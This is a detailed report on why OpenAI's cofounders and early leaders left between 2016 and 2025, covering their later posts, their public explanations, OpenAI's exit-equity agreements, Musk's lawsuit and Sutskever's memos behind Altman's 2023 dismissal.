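# The departure of OpenAI's cofounders and early leaders, 2018 to 2025

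## Who founded OpenAI, who left and where they went

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Eleven people founded it in December 2015. By August 2024 eight had left, and the three who remained were chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, and Wojciech Zaremba, a computer scientist who led teams working on language and code generation. Senior people who joined after the founding also left. The best known are Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival laboratory Anthropic, and Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer.

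Three founders remain in late 2026, two at the company and one, Zaremba, at the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that appoints the company's board. Altman is still chief executive and Brockman is still president. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported a joint proposal by the two men on 30 November and gave those titles. If anything, Brockman's role has grown. According to The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, he now oversees the consumer and enterprise product teams and the infrastructure build-out, after other senior leaders left in quick succession. Zaremba moved to the foundation in March 2026. Its chair, Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, named him head of AI resilience, a job that covers grants for biosecurity, AI model safety and the protection of children. Fortune (2026) still described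 him as working for the company, but Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, wrote that he had left "the frontier research world".

### From nonprofit laboratory to public benefit corporation

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would pursue AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. It promised that it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. It had received about $133 million by 2021.

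OpenAI has changed its legal form twice since then. In 2019 it created a capped-profit company, a subsidiary that could take investors' money and return at most 100 times what they had put in. The directors of the original charity, usually called the nonprofit board, kept control of the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, took 26 per cent of the corporation and kept the right to appoint and remove its directors.

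### The eleven founders and five early leaders

The usual list of cofounders comes from the 2015 announcement, in which OpenAI listed Ilya Sutskever as research director, Brockman as chief technology officer, seven "other founding members" and two co-chairs. In this report, "cofounder" means one of those eleven people. Amodei, Murati, Jan Leike, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph were early leaders, meaning senior executives or research heads who were not founders but joined before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

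Most of the founders' early dates and jobs come from the Observer's *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (July 2024). The date beside each latest position is when the person started it or when it was last reported, so someone may have since left a position with an old date.

| Name | Role at OpenAI | Left | First destination | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founders** | | | | |
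| Sam Altman | Co-chair; chief executive from 2019 | Remains | – | Chief executive (November 2026) |
| Greg Brockman | Chief technology officer, then president | Remains | – | President (November 2026) |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Led robotics, then language and code generation | Left the company for its foundation, March 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | Head of AI resilience at the foundation (June 2026) |
| Pamela Vagata | Engineering; exact role unclear | 2016 | Stripe | Managing partner, Pebblebed |
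| Trevor Blackwell | Founding researcher | 2017 | Y Combinator, where he was already a partner | Y Combinator partner until 2020; nothing later known |
| Vicki Cheung | Head of infrastructure | 2017 or 2018 | Lyft | Co-founded Gantry in 2020; current post not known |
| Andrej Karpathy | Research scientist | 2017; returned 2023; left again February 2024 | Tesla, then his own Eureka Labs | Anthropic (from May 2026) |
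| Durk Kingma | Led the Algorithms team | 2018 | Google Brain | Anthropic (from October 2024) |
| Elon Musk | Co-chair, director and donor | 2018 | None new; he already ran Tesla | Tesla; founded xAI in 2023 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Research director, then chief scientist | May 2024 | His own Safe Superintelligence | Safe Superintelligence (from June 2024) |
| John Schulman | Led reinforcement learning, then alignment science | August 2024 | Anthropic | Thinking Machines Lab (from February 2025) |
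| **Early leaders** | | | | |
| Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research | End of 2020 | Anthropic, as co-founder | Chief executive of Anthropic (2026) |
| Jan Leike | Co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people | May 2024 | Anthropic | Anthropic (from May 2024) |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | September 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab, as co-founder | Its chief executive (January 2026) |
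| Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | September 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab | Thinking Machines Lab (2025) |
| Barret Zoph | Vice-president of research | September 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab, as co-founder | OpenAI (from January 2026) |

Several of these people have moved more than once. Schulman spent about six months at Anthropic before he joined Murati's new company, Thinking Machines Lab. Goldman (2025) reported the move in February 2025 in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*. Karpathy left OpenAI for Tesla in 2017, returned in 2023, left again within a year and started Eureka Labs, an education company. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic's pre-training team, which is responsible for the large training runs that give a model its core knowledge. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* adds that he would help start a group using Anthropic's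 model, Claude, to speed up pre-training research.

Zoph, who had left OpenAI in the same month as two colleagues, returned sixteen months later, so not every exit of 2024 was permanent. In between, he founded Thinking Machines Lab with Murati and Luke Metz. In January 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that a group of the lab's key employees was returning to OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Mira Murati’s startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is losing two of its co-founders* identified the two departing co-founders as Zoph and Metz.

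McGrew probably left in September 2024. A news item in *All of the updates from OpenAI DevDay 2025* reports that he and Murati left together in November, but Fortune (2025) and TechCrunch both report that Murati left in September.

### Two founders left, or three?

In mid-July 2024 the Observer counted four remaining founders: Altman, Brockman, Schulman and Zaremba. In early August Schulman left for Anthropic and Brockman went on leave. Some outlets then reported three remaining founders and others two. The commentator M.G. Siegler went through the eleven names in *OpenAI Generates More Turmoil* and counted two, leaving out Brockman but noting that he had promised to return. Brockman did return, so three was the right figure.

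The denominator is just as open to argument. Musk gave money and sat on the board but never worked at OpenAI as an employee. Altman was not an employee in 2015 either; he was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups, and became full-time chief executive only in 2019. The Observer nonetheless called all eleven "founding employees". The share that had left by the end of August 2024 depends on which people go in:

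- all eleven names, with Brockman counted as gone: nine of eleven, or 82 per cent;
- all eleven names, with Brockman counted as present: eight of eleven, or 73 per cent;
- the same list without Musk: seven of ten, or 70 per cent;
- only the nine founding members, without the co-chairs: seven of nine, or 78 per cent.

Every version of the percentage is high, and Siegler called his "remarkable" for a company of OpenAI's importance. It may be, but he gave no figure for other companies of the same age, so we can't tell from the percentage whether OpenAI lost its founders unusually fast. The percentage also combines people who left eight years apart, some of whom the later coverage barely mentions.

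### Four quiet departures

Pamela Vagata was the first to leave. She came from Facebook, where she had built FBLearner Flow, its internal machine learning platform, and by 2016 she was a technical lead for AI at the payments company Stripe. Her stay at OpenAI was so short that it barely shows in her career history. NFX's *Investing Profile* lists her at Facebook until 2016 and at Stripe from 2016 to 2019, and Siegler noticed that her LinkedIn page did not list OpenAI. *Pamela Vagata*, the biography on the site of her venture capital firm, Pebblebed, credits her with helping to establish OpenAI's engineering foundation but gives no dates. She has not publicly given a reason for leaving.

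Trevor Blackwell left OpenAI in 2017, after about a year and a half, and there is no recorded reason for his departure either. He is a roboticist who ran a robotics company, Anybots, from 2001 to 2012. He also co-founded Y Combinator, where he met Altman, and remained a partner there throughout his time at OpenAI and until 2020. Judging from these dates, his departure looks more like the end of a side project than a resignation.

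Vicki Cheung explained why she left in an undated HashiCorp interview, *In Conversation With Vicki Cheung*. She said she joined before the organisation formally existed, when she and Brockman were working in his apartment. Her job interview was to repair his Kubernetes cluster (Kubernetes is software for running programs across many machines), though she had never heard of Kubernetes. She went on to run OpenAI's infrastructure. She said she left after asking herself what impact she wanted to have in the next few years. She had decided that she cared about helping people grow and wanted time for diversity and inclusion in the technology industry, and management seemed the way to do both. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, she led the team that built its computing platform.

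Her only complaint about OpenAI in that account was technical, and she did not mention safety, money or Altman. Engineers had designed the available tools for web services, so her team was always working against the tools when it trained models. That problem gave her the idea for Gantry, a company she founded with Josh Tobin, another early OpenAI employee, to help engineers see how their models perform in use. She may have left other grievances out of a friendly interview given while launching a startup. But the reason she gave is specific and fits what she did next.

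Siegler dates her departure to 2017, while the Observer reports that she left for Lyft in 2018. An exit around the turn of the year would fit both, since Siegler also writes that she spent just over two years at OpenAI. Tobin has since returned to OpenAI, where, according to South Park Commons' *Gantry*, he leads research on agentic products (AI that carries out tasks on a user's behalf).

Durk Kingma led OpenAI's Algorithms team until 2018, then joined Google Brain, an AI laboratory that Google later merged with DeepMind, where he had spent two summers as a doctoral student. After six years at Google, he moved to Anthropic in October 2024. He has not publicly given a reason for leaving OpenAI, and his later choice of Anthropic is not evidence of one, since the company did not exist when he left.

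### When they left and what they joined

The exits fall into three clusters. From 2016 to 2018, six founders left: Vagata, Blackwell, Cheung, Karpathy, Kingma and Musk. From 2020 to 2021, Amodei and a group of colleagues, none of them OpenAI founders, left to start Anthropic. In 2024, the founders Karpathy (for the second time), Sutskever and Schulman left, along with the early leaders Leike, Murati, McGrew and Zoph.

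The famous figure combines departures from two periods. Of the eight departed founders, five had left for good by the end of 2018, before OpenAI had a capped-profit company and about four years before ChatGPT was released. The other three left in 2024. Siegler guessed that the early exits had to do with how hard the first years were, and tied the later ones to the tension between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its business. He was an outside commentator and said he was reading between the lines. But he was right to separate the two periods, because an explanation that fits Sutskever's departure in 2024 may not apply to Vagata's in 2016.

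Where people went also changed over the same years. Most of the first cluster went into other industries. Vagata went to payments, Cheung to ride-hailing, Karpathy to Tesla's driver-assistance software, and Blackwell back to startup investing. Only Kingma went straight to a rival laboratory. In the later clusters, nearly everyone joined a competitor, as Schulman and Leike did, or started a company, often a competing one such as Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab. Karpathy's Eureka Labs was the exception among the new companies, and he has since joined Anthropic.

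Many people who leave OpenAI start companies. *The OpenAI mafia* (Rollet and Davis, 2026) listed 18 startups founded by OpenAI alumni. Investors had also become willing to invest far more. Thinking Machines Lab's first funding round, in July 2025, raised $2 billion according to TechCrunch. That is about fifteen times what OpenAI had collected from donors by 2021. A research leader who was unhappy at OpenAI in 2024, or ambitious, could leave and keep building large models. Five of the eight departed founders have joined or founded companies that compete with OpenAI: Musk, Sutskever, Schulman, Kingma and Karpathy.

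## The reasons that the leavers gave in public

Seven founders and early leaders left OpenAI in 2024, and only Jan Leike criticised the company when he left. The other six thanked their colleagues and gave either personal reasons or none.

### Karpathy, Sutskever and Leike

Karpathy left in February. He wrote on X that he was not leaving because of any event, problem or drama, and that he planned to work on personal projects. He also praised OpenAI's team and its plans. His explanation is easy to believe because he had left OpenAI once before and he started Eureka Labs that summer.

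Sutskever's note of 14 May is harder to interpret. He had sent three other directors of the nonprofit board a memo setting out the case against Altman, and in November 2023 the four of them dismissed Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat and then "seemed to disappear" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). In the note, six months later, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and that it would be "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati. He said he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) includes the full text with the other statements of that week.

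Sutskever had said he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal, so his departure statement may have been sincere. But he didn't explain how he had come to trust a chief executive he had tried to remove six months earlier.

Leike's first announcement, in the same week, said only "I resigned." On 17 May, the day after his last day, he explained why in a series of posts. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and they had reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should put far more of its effort into preparing for its next models, including work on security, monitoring and the effects on society. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". By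 safety culture he meant, roughly, how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with speed or revenue.

Altman answered that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and Brockman then published a longer reply, in which they cited their work on releasing GPT-4 safely and the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe. They also wrote that they would delay releases if a model had not yet met their safety bar. They did not address Leike's complaint about computing power, which was the easiest part of his criticism to check. In a TechCrunch report quoted by Mowshowitz, a member of the team supported that complaint, saying that OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power but often refused requests for a fraction of that.

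### Leike and Schulman

Schulman took over Leike's responsibility for AGI safety in May, though without a dedicated team. Less than three months later he too left for Anthropic, where Leike was already working. In a note to colleagues, which the forum post *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* reproduces, he wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment (research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend) and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he was "not leaving due to lack of support" for alignment research and described OpenAI's leaders as "very committed to investing in this area".

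Leike and Schulman held much the same responsibility at OpenAI in 2024 and both left for Anthropic, but they described OpenAI in nearly opposite terms. Both accounts could be right. Leike was writing about the months before May, while Schulman wrote in August, after a public embarrassment had given OpenAI's leaders good reason to be generous toward alignment research. Schulman had also spent much of his time on the training methods behind ChatGPT, and a company has a commercial reason to fund that kind of alignment work because it improves the product. Leike's team studied how to control AI systems that did not exist yet, which brought in no revenue.

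Schulman wrote about support for one field of research, whereas Leike's complaint covered security, monitoring and the order of the company's priorities. A company can pay its alignment researchers well and still release products faster than they would like. Schulman's note also hints at a further explanation, since he hoped to work "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". Several of OpenAI's best-known alignment researchers had left by August, so he could have had the leaders' backing and still lacked colleagues in his field.

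The difference in scope is the most convincing explanation because it follows from the wording. The difference in timing explains the disagreement only if OpenAI changed its behaviour over the summer, which Schulman did not say. The two accounts are still hard to reconcile on computing power. The leaders may have been committed to investing in alignment but slow to provide it with computers, in which case Schulman's phrase "very committed" was generous.

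Schulman's tone was kind throughout. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes him as confident that OpenAI would "continue to thrive without me", and includes a reply in which Altman called him "a great friend to all of us".

### Three exits on 25 September

Murati announced on 25 September 2024 that she was leaving after six and a half years to "create the time and space to do my own exploration". She called OpenAI the pinnacle of AI innovation, wrote warmly of Altman, and promised to help with the handover. Her representative declined to add anything, according to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart*.

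Later on the day Murati announced her departure, Altman announced that McGrew and Zoph were leaving too. McGrew wrote that it was time to take a break, and Zoph called his exit a personal decision about the next phase of his career. Altman told staff that the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably". He admitted that the change was abrupt. Murati had told him only that morning, according to his note in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024).

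Altman, who had an interest in calming staff and investors, said that Murati, McGrew and Zoph had decided to leave independently of one another. OpenAI was then raising money at a reported valuation of $150 billion and planning to loosen the nonprofit's control. Murati and Zoph later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, and McGrew became an outside adviser to it. These ties might mean that the three had planned to leave together, or equally that former colleagues who liked each other stayed in touch. It is unclear from their notes which explanation is right.

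Murati's farewell note in September 2024 also did not mention the fight over Altman's leadership. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, it made her interim chief executive. In March 2024, the New York Times reported that she had played a "pivotal role" in his removal. She publicly defended her conduct and accused the former board of trying to "scapegoat" her with misleading claims.

### Brockman's leave

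In early August 2024, when Schulman announced his exit, Brockman said he was taking a sabbatical until the end of the year, his "first time to relax since co-founding OpenAI 9 years ago". He added that the mission was far from complete.

According to later accounts in the Wall Street Journal and Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*, many employees had asked Altman to rein Brockman in, and Murati had complained that Brockman's closeness to Altman made her job impossible. Those complaints give Altman a possible motive for wanting Brockman away for a while, but they do not prove that Altman asked him to go. Brockman also had a good reason of his own to take a sabbatical, since he had gone nine years without a proper break.

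Brockman came back on 12 November, about seven weeks earlier than planned. "Longest vacation of my life complete," he wrote in a post quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman returns to ChatGPT maker* (2024). Bloomberg (2024) reported his return, citing a memo he sent to staff. He and Altman had been working out a new role for him focused on major technical problems.

Brockman's leave did not amount to a departure, because he set an end date when he announced it, took no other job and returned before that date. He has resigned from OpenAI only once, in protest within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023, and he returned a few days later.

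Parekh (2026), in *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman*, traced how Brockman's role later grew. When Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, went on medical leave in April 2026, Brockman took over product development. A reorganisation then gave him nearly all of the commercial operation, which OpenAI calls "scaling". Simo stepped down in July. In August the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left after eight months, and the long-serving executive Brad Lightcap announced that he would leave too. Asked on CNBC about the turnover, Brockman replied, "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant." He now reports only to Altman.

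### Why Amodei's group left, and other later remarks

OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's exit on 29 December 2020. It said that he and a handful of colleagues planned a project with less product development and more research. The colleagues included his sister Daniela Amodei, who ran safety and policy; Jack Clark, the policy director; and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of the language model GPT-3. They founded Anthropic in 2021.

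Amodei gave his reasons in interviews years later. He told Fortune in 2023 that his group had believed more strongly than their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that this alone would not make them safe. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that people were wrong to think he had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, its main investor. He said he had not objected to selling AI either, since he had helped build GPT-3 and bring it to market. He had disagreed about how cautiously to do these things, and about how much honesty and trust there should be inside the organisation. He had concluded that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own.

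Dario Amodei runs a competitor that sells itself on safety, and he was speaking years after the event, so his account partly serves to promote his company. But he also rejected a more flattering story, that principled researchers left over Microsoft's money, which makes the rest of his account more credible. Like Leike, he had disagreed with the leadership and decided that he couldn't change its direction from inside.

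The founders who left in 2024 have been less open. When Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, he and his co-founders wrote that its business model would shield its work from short-term commercial pressure, which seems to be a comment on OpenAI, though they did not name it. Schulman left Anthropic after about six months, and said only that he had enjoyed the research environment and had found another opportunity "extremely compelling". His quick move suggests that the wish to do alignment research at Anthropic was a smaller part of why he left OpenAI than he indicated in his August note, though it does not show that his explanation was false.

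### How the exit papers worked

Until late May 2024, some leavers had another reason to be polite. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company, and threatened to take away the equity of those who refused.

Much of the pay at OpenAI came as units that gave the holder a share of the company's profits. The units vested after a period of service, and the employee would normally then own them permanently. But under the joining papers, anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose even the vested units. Few new employees thought much about this condition, since a general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past events.

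The document they received on leaving went much further. It banned them from ever criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public information, and from telling anyone that the agreement existed. Anyone who broke it could be liable for all the damage OpenAI suffered. In two cases Kelsey Piper reviewed for Vox, the company gave people seven days to sign. When one man refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future sales. OpenAI is a private company and employees could sell units only at sales it organised, so his would have been worth little to him.

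Piper published her first story on 17 May 2024, the day of Leike's posts. The next day Altman apologised and wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Piper reported that in April 2023 Altman had signed company documents containing the clawback powers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. Altman could have signed the documents without reading them, but a power to cancel employees' earned pay is a major provision to overlook. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in a court declaration filed during Musk's lawsuit that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement, Fortune (2025) reported.

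OpenAI backed down on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it promised not to cancel vested units, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and released former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". That exception could matter most for senior people, who are more likely to have negotiated mutual promises. OpenAI also kept its discretion over who could sell units, although a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked.

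### Who was bound?

The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. When it appeared, only five had publicly reported being released from them. One of the five, Beth Barnes, head of research at the AI evaluation group METR, confirmed that she had signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity that made up 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Neither was a founder or early leader, and there is little on record about those who were.

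| Leaver | Exit terms at the time | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2020–21 | Vested equity depended on signing | No confirmation that Amodei signed; the forum post listed Clark as possibly bound |
| Karpathy, February 2024 | The same | No confirmation either way |
| Sutskever, May 2024 | The same, until nine days after his announcement | No confirmation either way |
| Leike, May 2024 | The same, until a week after his last day | Criticised OpenAI before it withdrew the terms |
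| Schulman, August 2024; Murati, McGrew and Zoph, September 2024 | OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard papers | No agreement known |

Schulman, Murati, McGrew and Zoph left after OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to cancel the vested equity of leavers who did not sign its exit agreement. The threat therefore cannot explain why they were so gracious, unless they had made private agreements. It might explain Sutskever's silence. Leike published his criticism while the threat still stood and he had most of the 60 days left in which to sign. He was risking money, which is evidence that he was sincere, though he joined a rival before the end of the month.

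Barnes doubted that the clause was the main reason former employees stayed quiet. She had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements mattered more, because they already covered anything an employee had seen inside the company. She also thought a laboratory's informal power to make life harder for a critic's friends and collaborators mattered more. Both remained after OpenAI's changes in May 2024.

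The later leavers also had ordinary reasons to be tactful. People rarely insult longtime colleagues in a farewell note. Anyone who still held units depended on OpenAI to arrange a sale, and anyone planning a company would soon be asking investors for money and former colleagues to join. Murati, Zoph and Sutskever all later founded companies. A friendly note written in these circumstances is weak evidence that the writer was content, and no evidence that the writer was secretly alarmed about safety.

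## What emails, memos and sworn testimony show

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. The case made public much of the founders' private writing, including emails, text messages and Brockman's journal, as well as depositions (sworn testimony recorded before a trial). Some of this material dates from 2017, when the founders were arguing over money and control. The rest concerns Altman's dismissal in November 2023.

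### Musk's exit

On 20 February 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk would leave its board but continue to donate and advise. It explained that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict". This explanation was true but omitted a fight over who would control OpenAI.

OpenAI (2024) published some of the emails and texts from that fight while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. It chose which messages to include and blacked out some passages, so the selection is not a complete record. But the messages were written years before the lawsuit, and several reflect poorly on OpenAI.

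The founders' first problem was money. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. That would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. After that, spending would have to grow exponentially, and he thought the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. Donations on that scale looked unlikely. Musk said the same month, according to a text from Brockman, that a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might not be any more, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

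They spent about six weeks that autumn negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, reported that he was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 per cent. OpenAI says he also insisted on being chief executive. Musk had his wealth manager set up a public benefit corporation, registered on 15 September, to serve as the new OpenAI.

How much control Musk wanted is less clear than OpenAI's summary suggests. OpenAI quotes him as writing that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". The same sentence continues "but this will change quickly". Musk then sketched a board of 12 to 16 people on which he would end up with about a quarter of the votes. OpenAI printed the full email below its summary.

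Sutskever and Brockman did not believe that Musk's control would fade. On 20 September 2017 they wrote that the terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended now. They admitted that they had been close to committing the day before, and that the prospect of a financial return had kept them from pressing the point. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motive.

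Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

OpenAI says Musk then proposed merging it into Tesla, which could immediately give it a billion-dollar budget. According to its timeline, Musk told the others in an email of 31 January 2018 that they were on a path to certain failure unless they merged with Tesla. In the email, Musk did write that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", but he named two ways to avoid this, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and suggested that they might do both.

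Brockman's journal contains better evidence for the Tesla proposal. Musk's lawyers had obtained the journal and quoted short pieces in court, and OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In November 2017 Brockman wrote that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla", which suggests that someone had proposed Tesla.

Other entries are more awkward for OpenAI. On 6 November, Brockman wrote of Musk, "The true answer is that we want him out." He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI into a for-profit without Musk. OpenAI says the others considered removing Musk from the board and decided that it would be wrong. That may be so, but Musk resigned three months later, which was what Brockman had privately wanted.

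Musk most likely left because he could not have the control he wanted and did not believe OpenAI could raise enough money without Tesla. He told staff at a farewell meeting that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, so the conflict of interest cited in the announcement was also real. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change.

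### Karpathy's move to Tesla

Musk's conflict of interest between OpenAI and Tesla already existed while he was OpenAI's co-chair. OpenAI says that in early 2017 he asked it to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Karpathy, Sutskever, Brockman and a colleague, Scott Gray, spent significant time on the job, and Musk ended up recruiting Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, to Tesla full time.

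OpenAI published this account to show that Musk had used a charity to benefit his companies. It explains how Karpathy got the offer, but not why he took it. OpenAI also argued in court that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its employees for a rival business. This defence applies when claimants have themselves behaved badly in the matter. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), the jury did not reach that defence.

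### Musk's account and the verdict

Musk was the first witness when the trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He testified that he had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit counterpoint to Google's DeepMind, and his lawyers argued that he had donated on that condition. When Altman asked him in 2015 for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. Musk eventually gave $38 million. After resigning from the board, he wrote that he would keep paying the rent and would support OpenAI "in spirit". He said he realised only in late 2022, because of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity.

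Parts of the written record support Musk. In September 2017 he told the others to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or leave, and Altman reassured him. Brockman wrote in his journal that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". By OpenAI's own account, Musk later turned down equity in its for-profit arm, which suggests that he did not mainly want to profit from it.

Musk had set up a for-profit OpenAI five days before he told the others to remain a nonprofit. His court filing quoted him as insisting on a call that OpenAI stay an essentially philanthropic endeavour. But the notes of that call show him asking how to turn the nonprofit into something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp", meaning a company with shareholders. He seems to have cared about both the mission and being in charge of it.

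Altman testified that Musk's attempts to gain control had worried him. He said that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to that control if he died, Musk answered that it should perhaps pass to his children. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, also reported that Altman felt Musk had "abandoned us" by leaving. Altman had strong reason to describe Musk this way. Sutskever, who had once tried to remove Altman, had less reason to take his side, but also said that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me".

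The court did not choose between these accounts. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing his claims. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the case (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

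Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals. The judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win, and it is unclear whether Musk has filed one. A ruling on the merits would have settled whether the other founders broke a promise to him as a donor, but not why he left.

### Sutskever's memos and Altman's dismissal

In the autumn of 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were founders. The other three, all independent directors, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

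Sutskever gave a deposition on 1 October 2025, and parts of it are public as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it was not feasible. Then several directors left in quick succession, leaving a board whose majority was, in his words, "not obviously friendly with Sam". He discussed Altman's conduct with the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Reuters reported from the trial that he had also talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman.

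On the first page of the resulting 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

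Sutskever sent the directors a separate memo criticising Brockman. Less is known about this memo. Sutskever's lawyers had a copy, but Musk's lawyers complained at the deposition that they had never received it.

In the main memo, Sutskever also wrote that Dario Amodei, who had left earlier, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know the conditions precisely, but his overall sense was that they were unfair. Amodei has explained his exit as a matter of caution and trust. The two accounts are compatible, since a research head who distrusted the leadership might well have asked for more power. But if Sutskever is right, the group that founded Anthropic had also been competing for control of OpenAI's research. Sutskever was on the other side, so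 his description may be unfair.

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight.

That weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei but did not know which side had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. The other directors were much more open to it, he said, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

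Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly about Altman's dismissal, but nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to leave. The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that this would be consistent with the company's mission. Sutskever disagreed and signed the letter himself, and he said at the trial that he had done so to save the company. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal.

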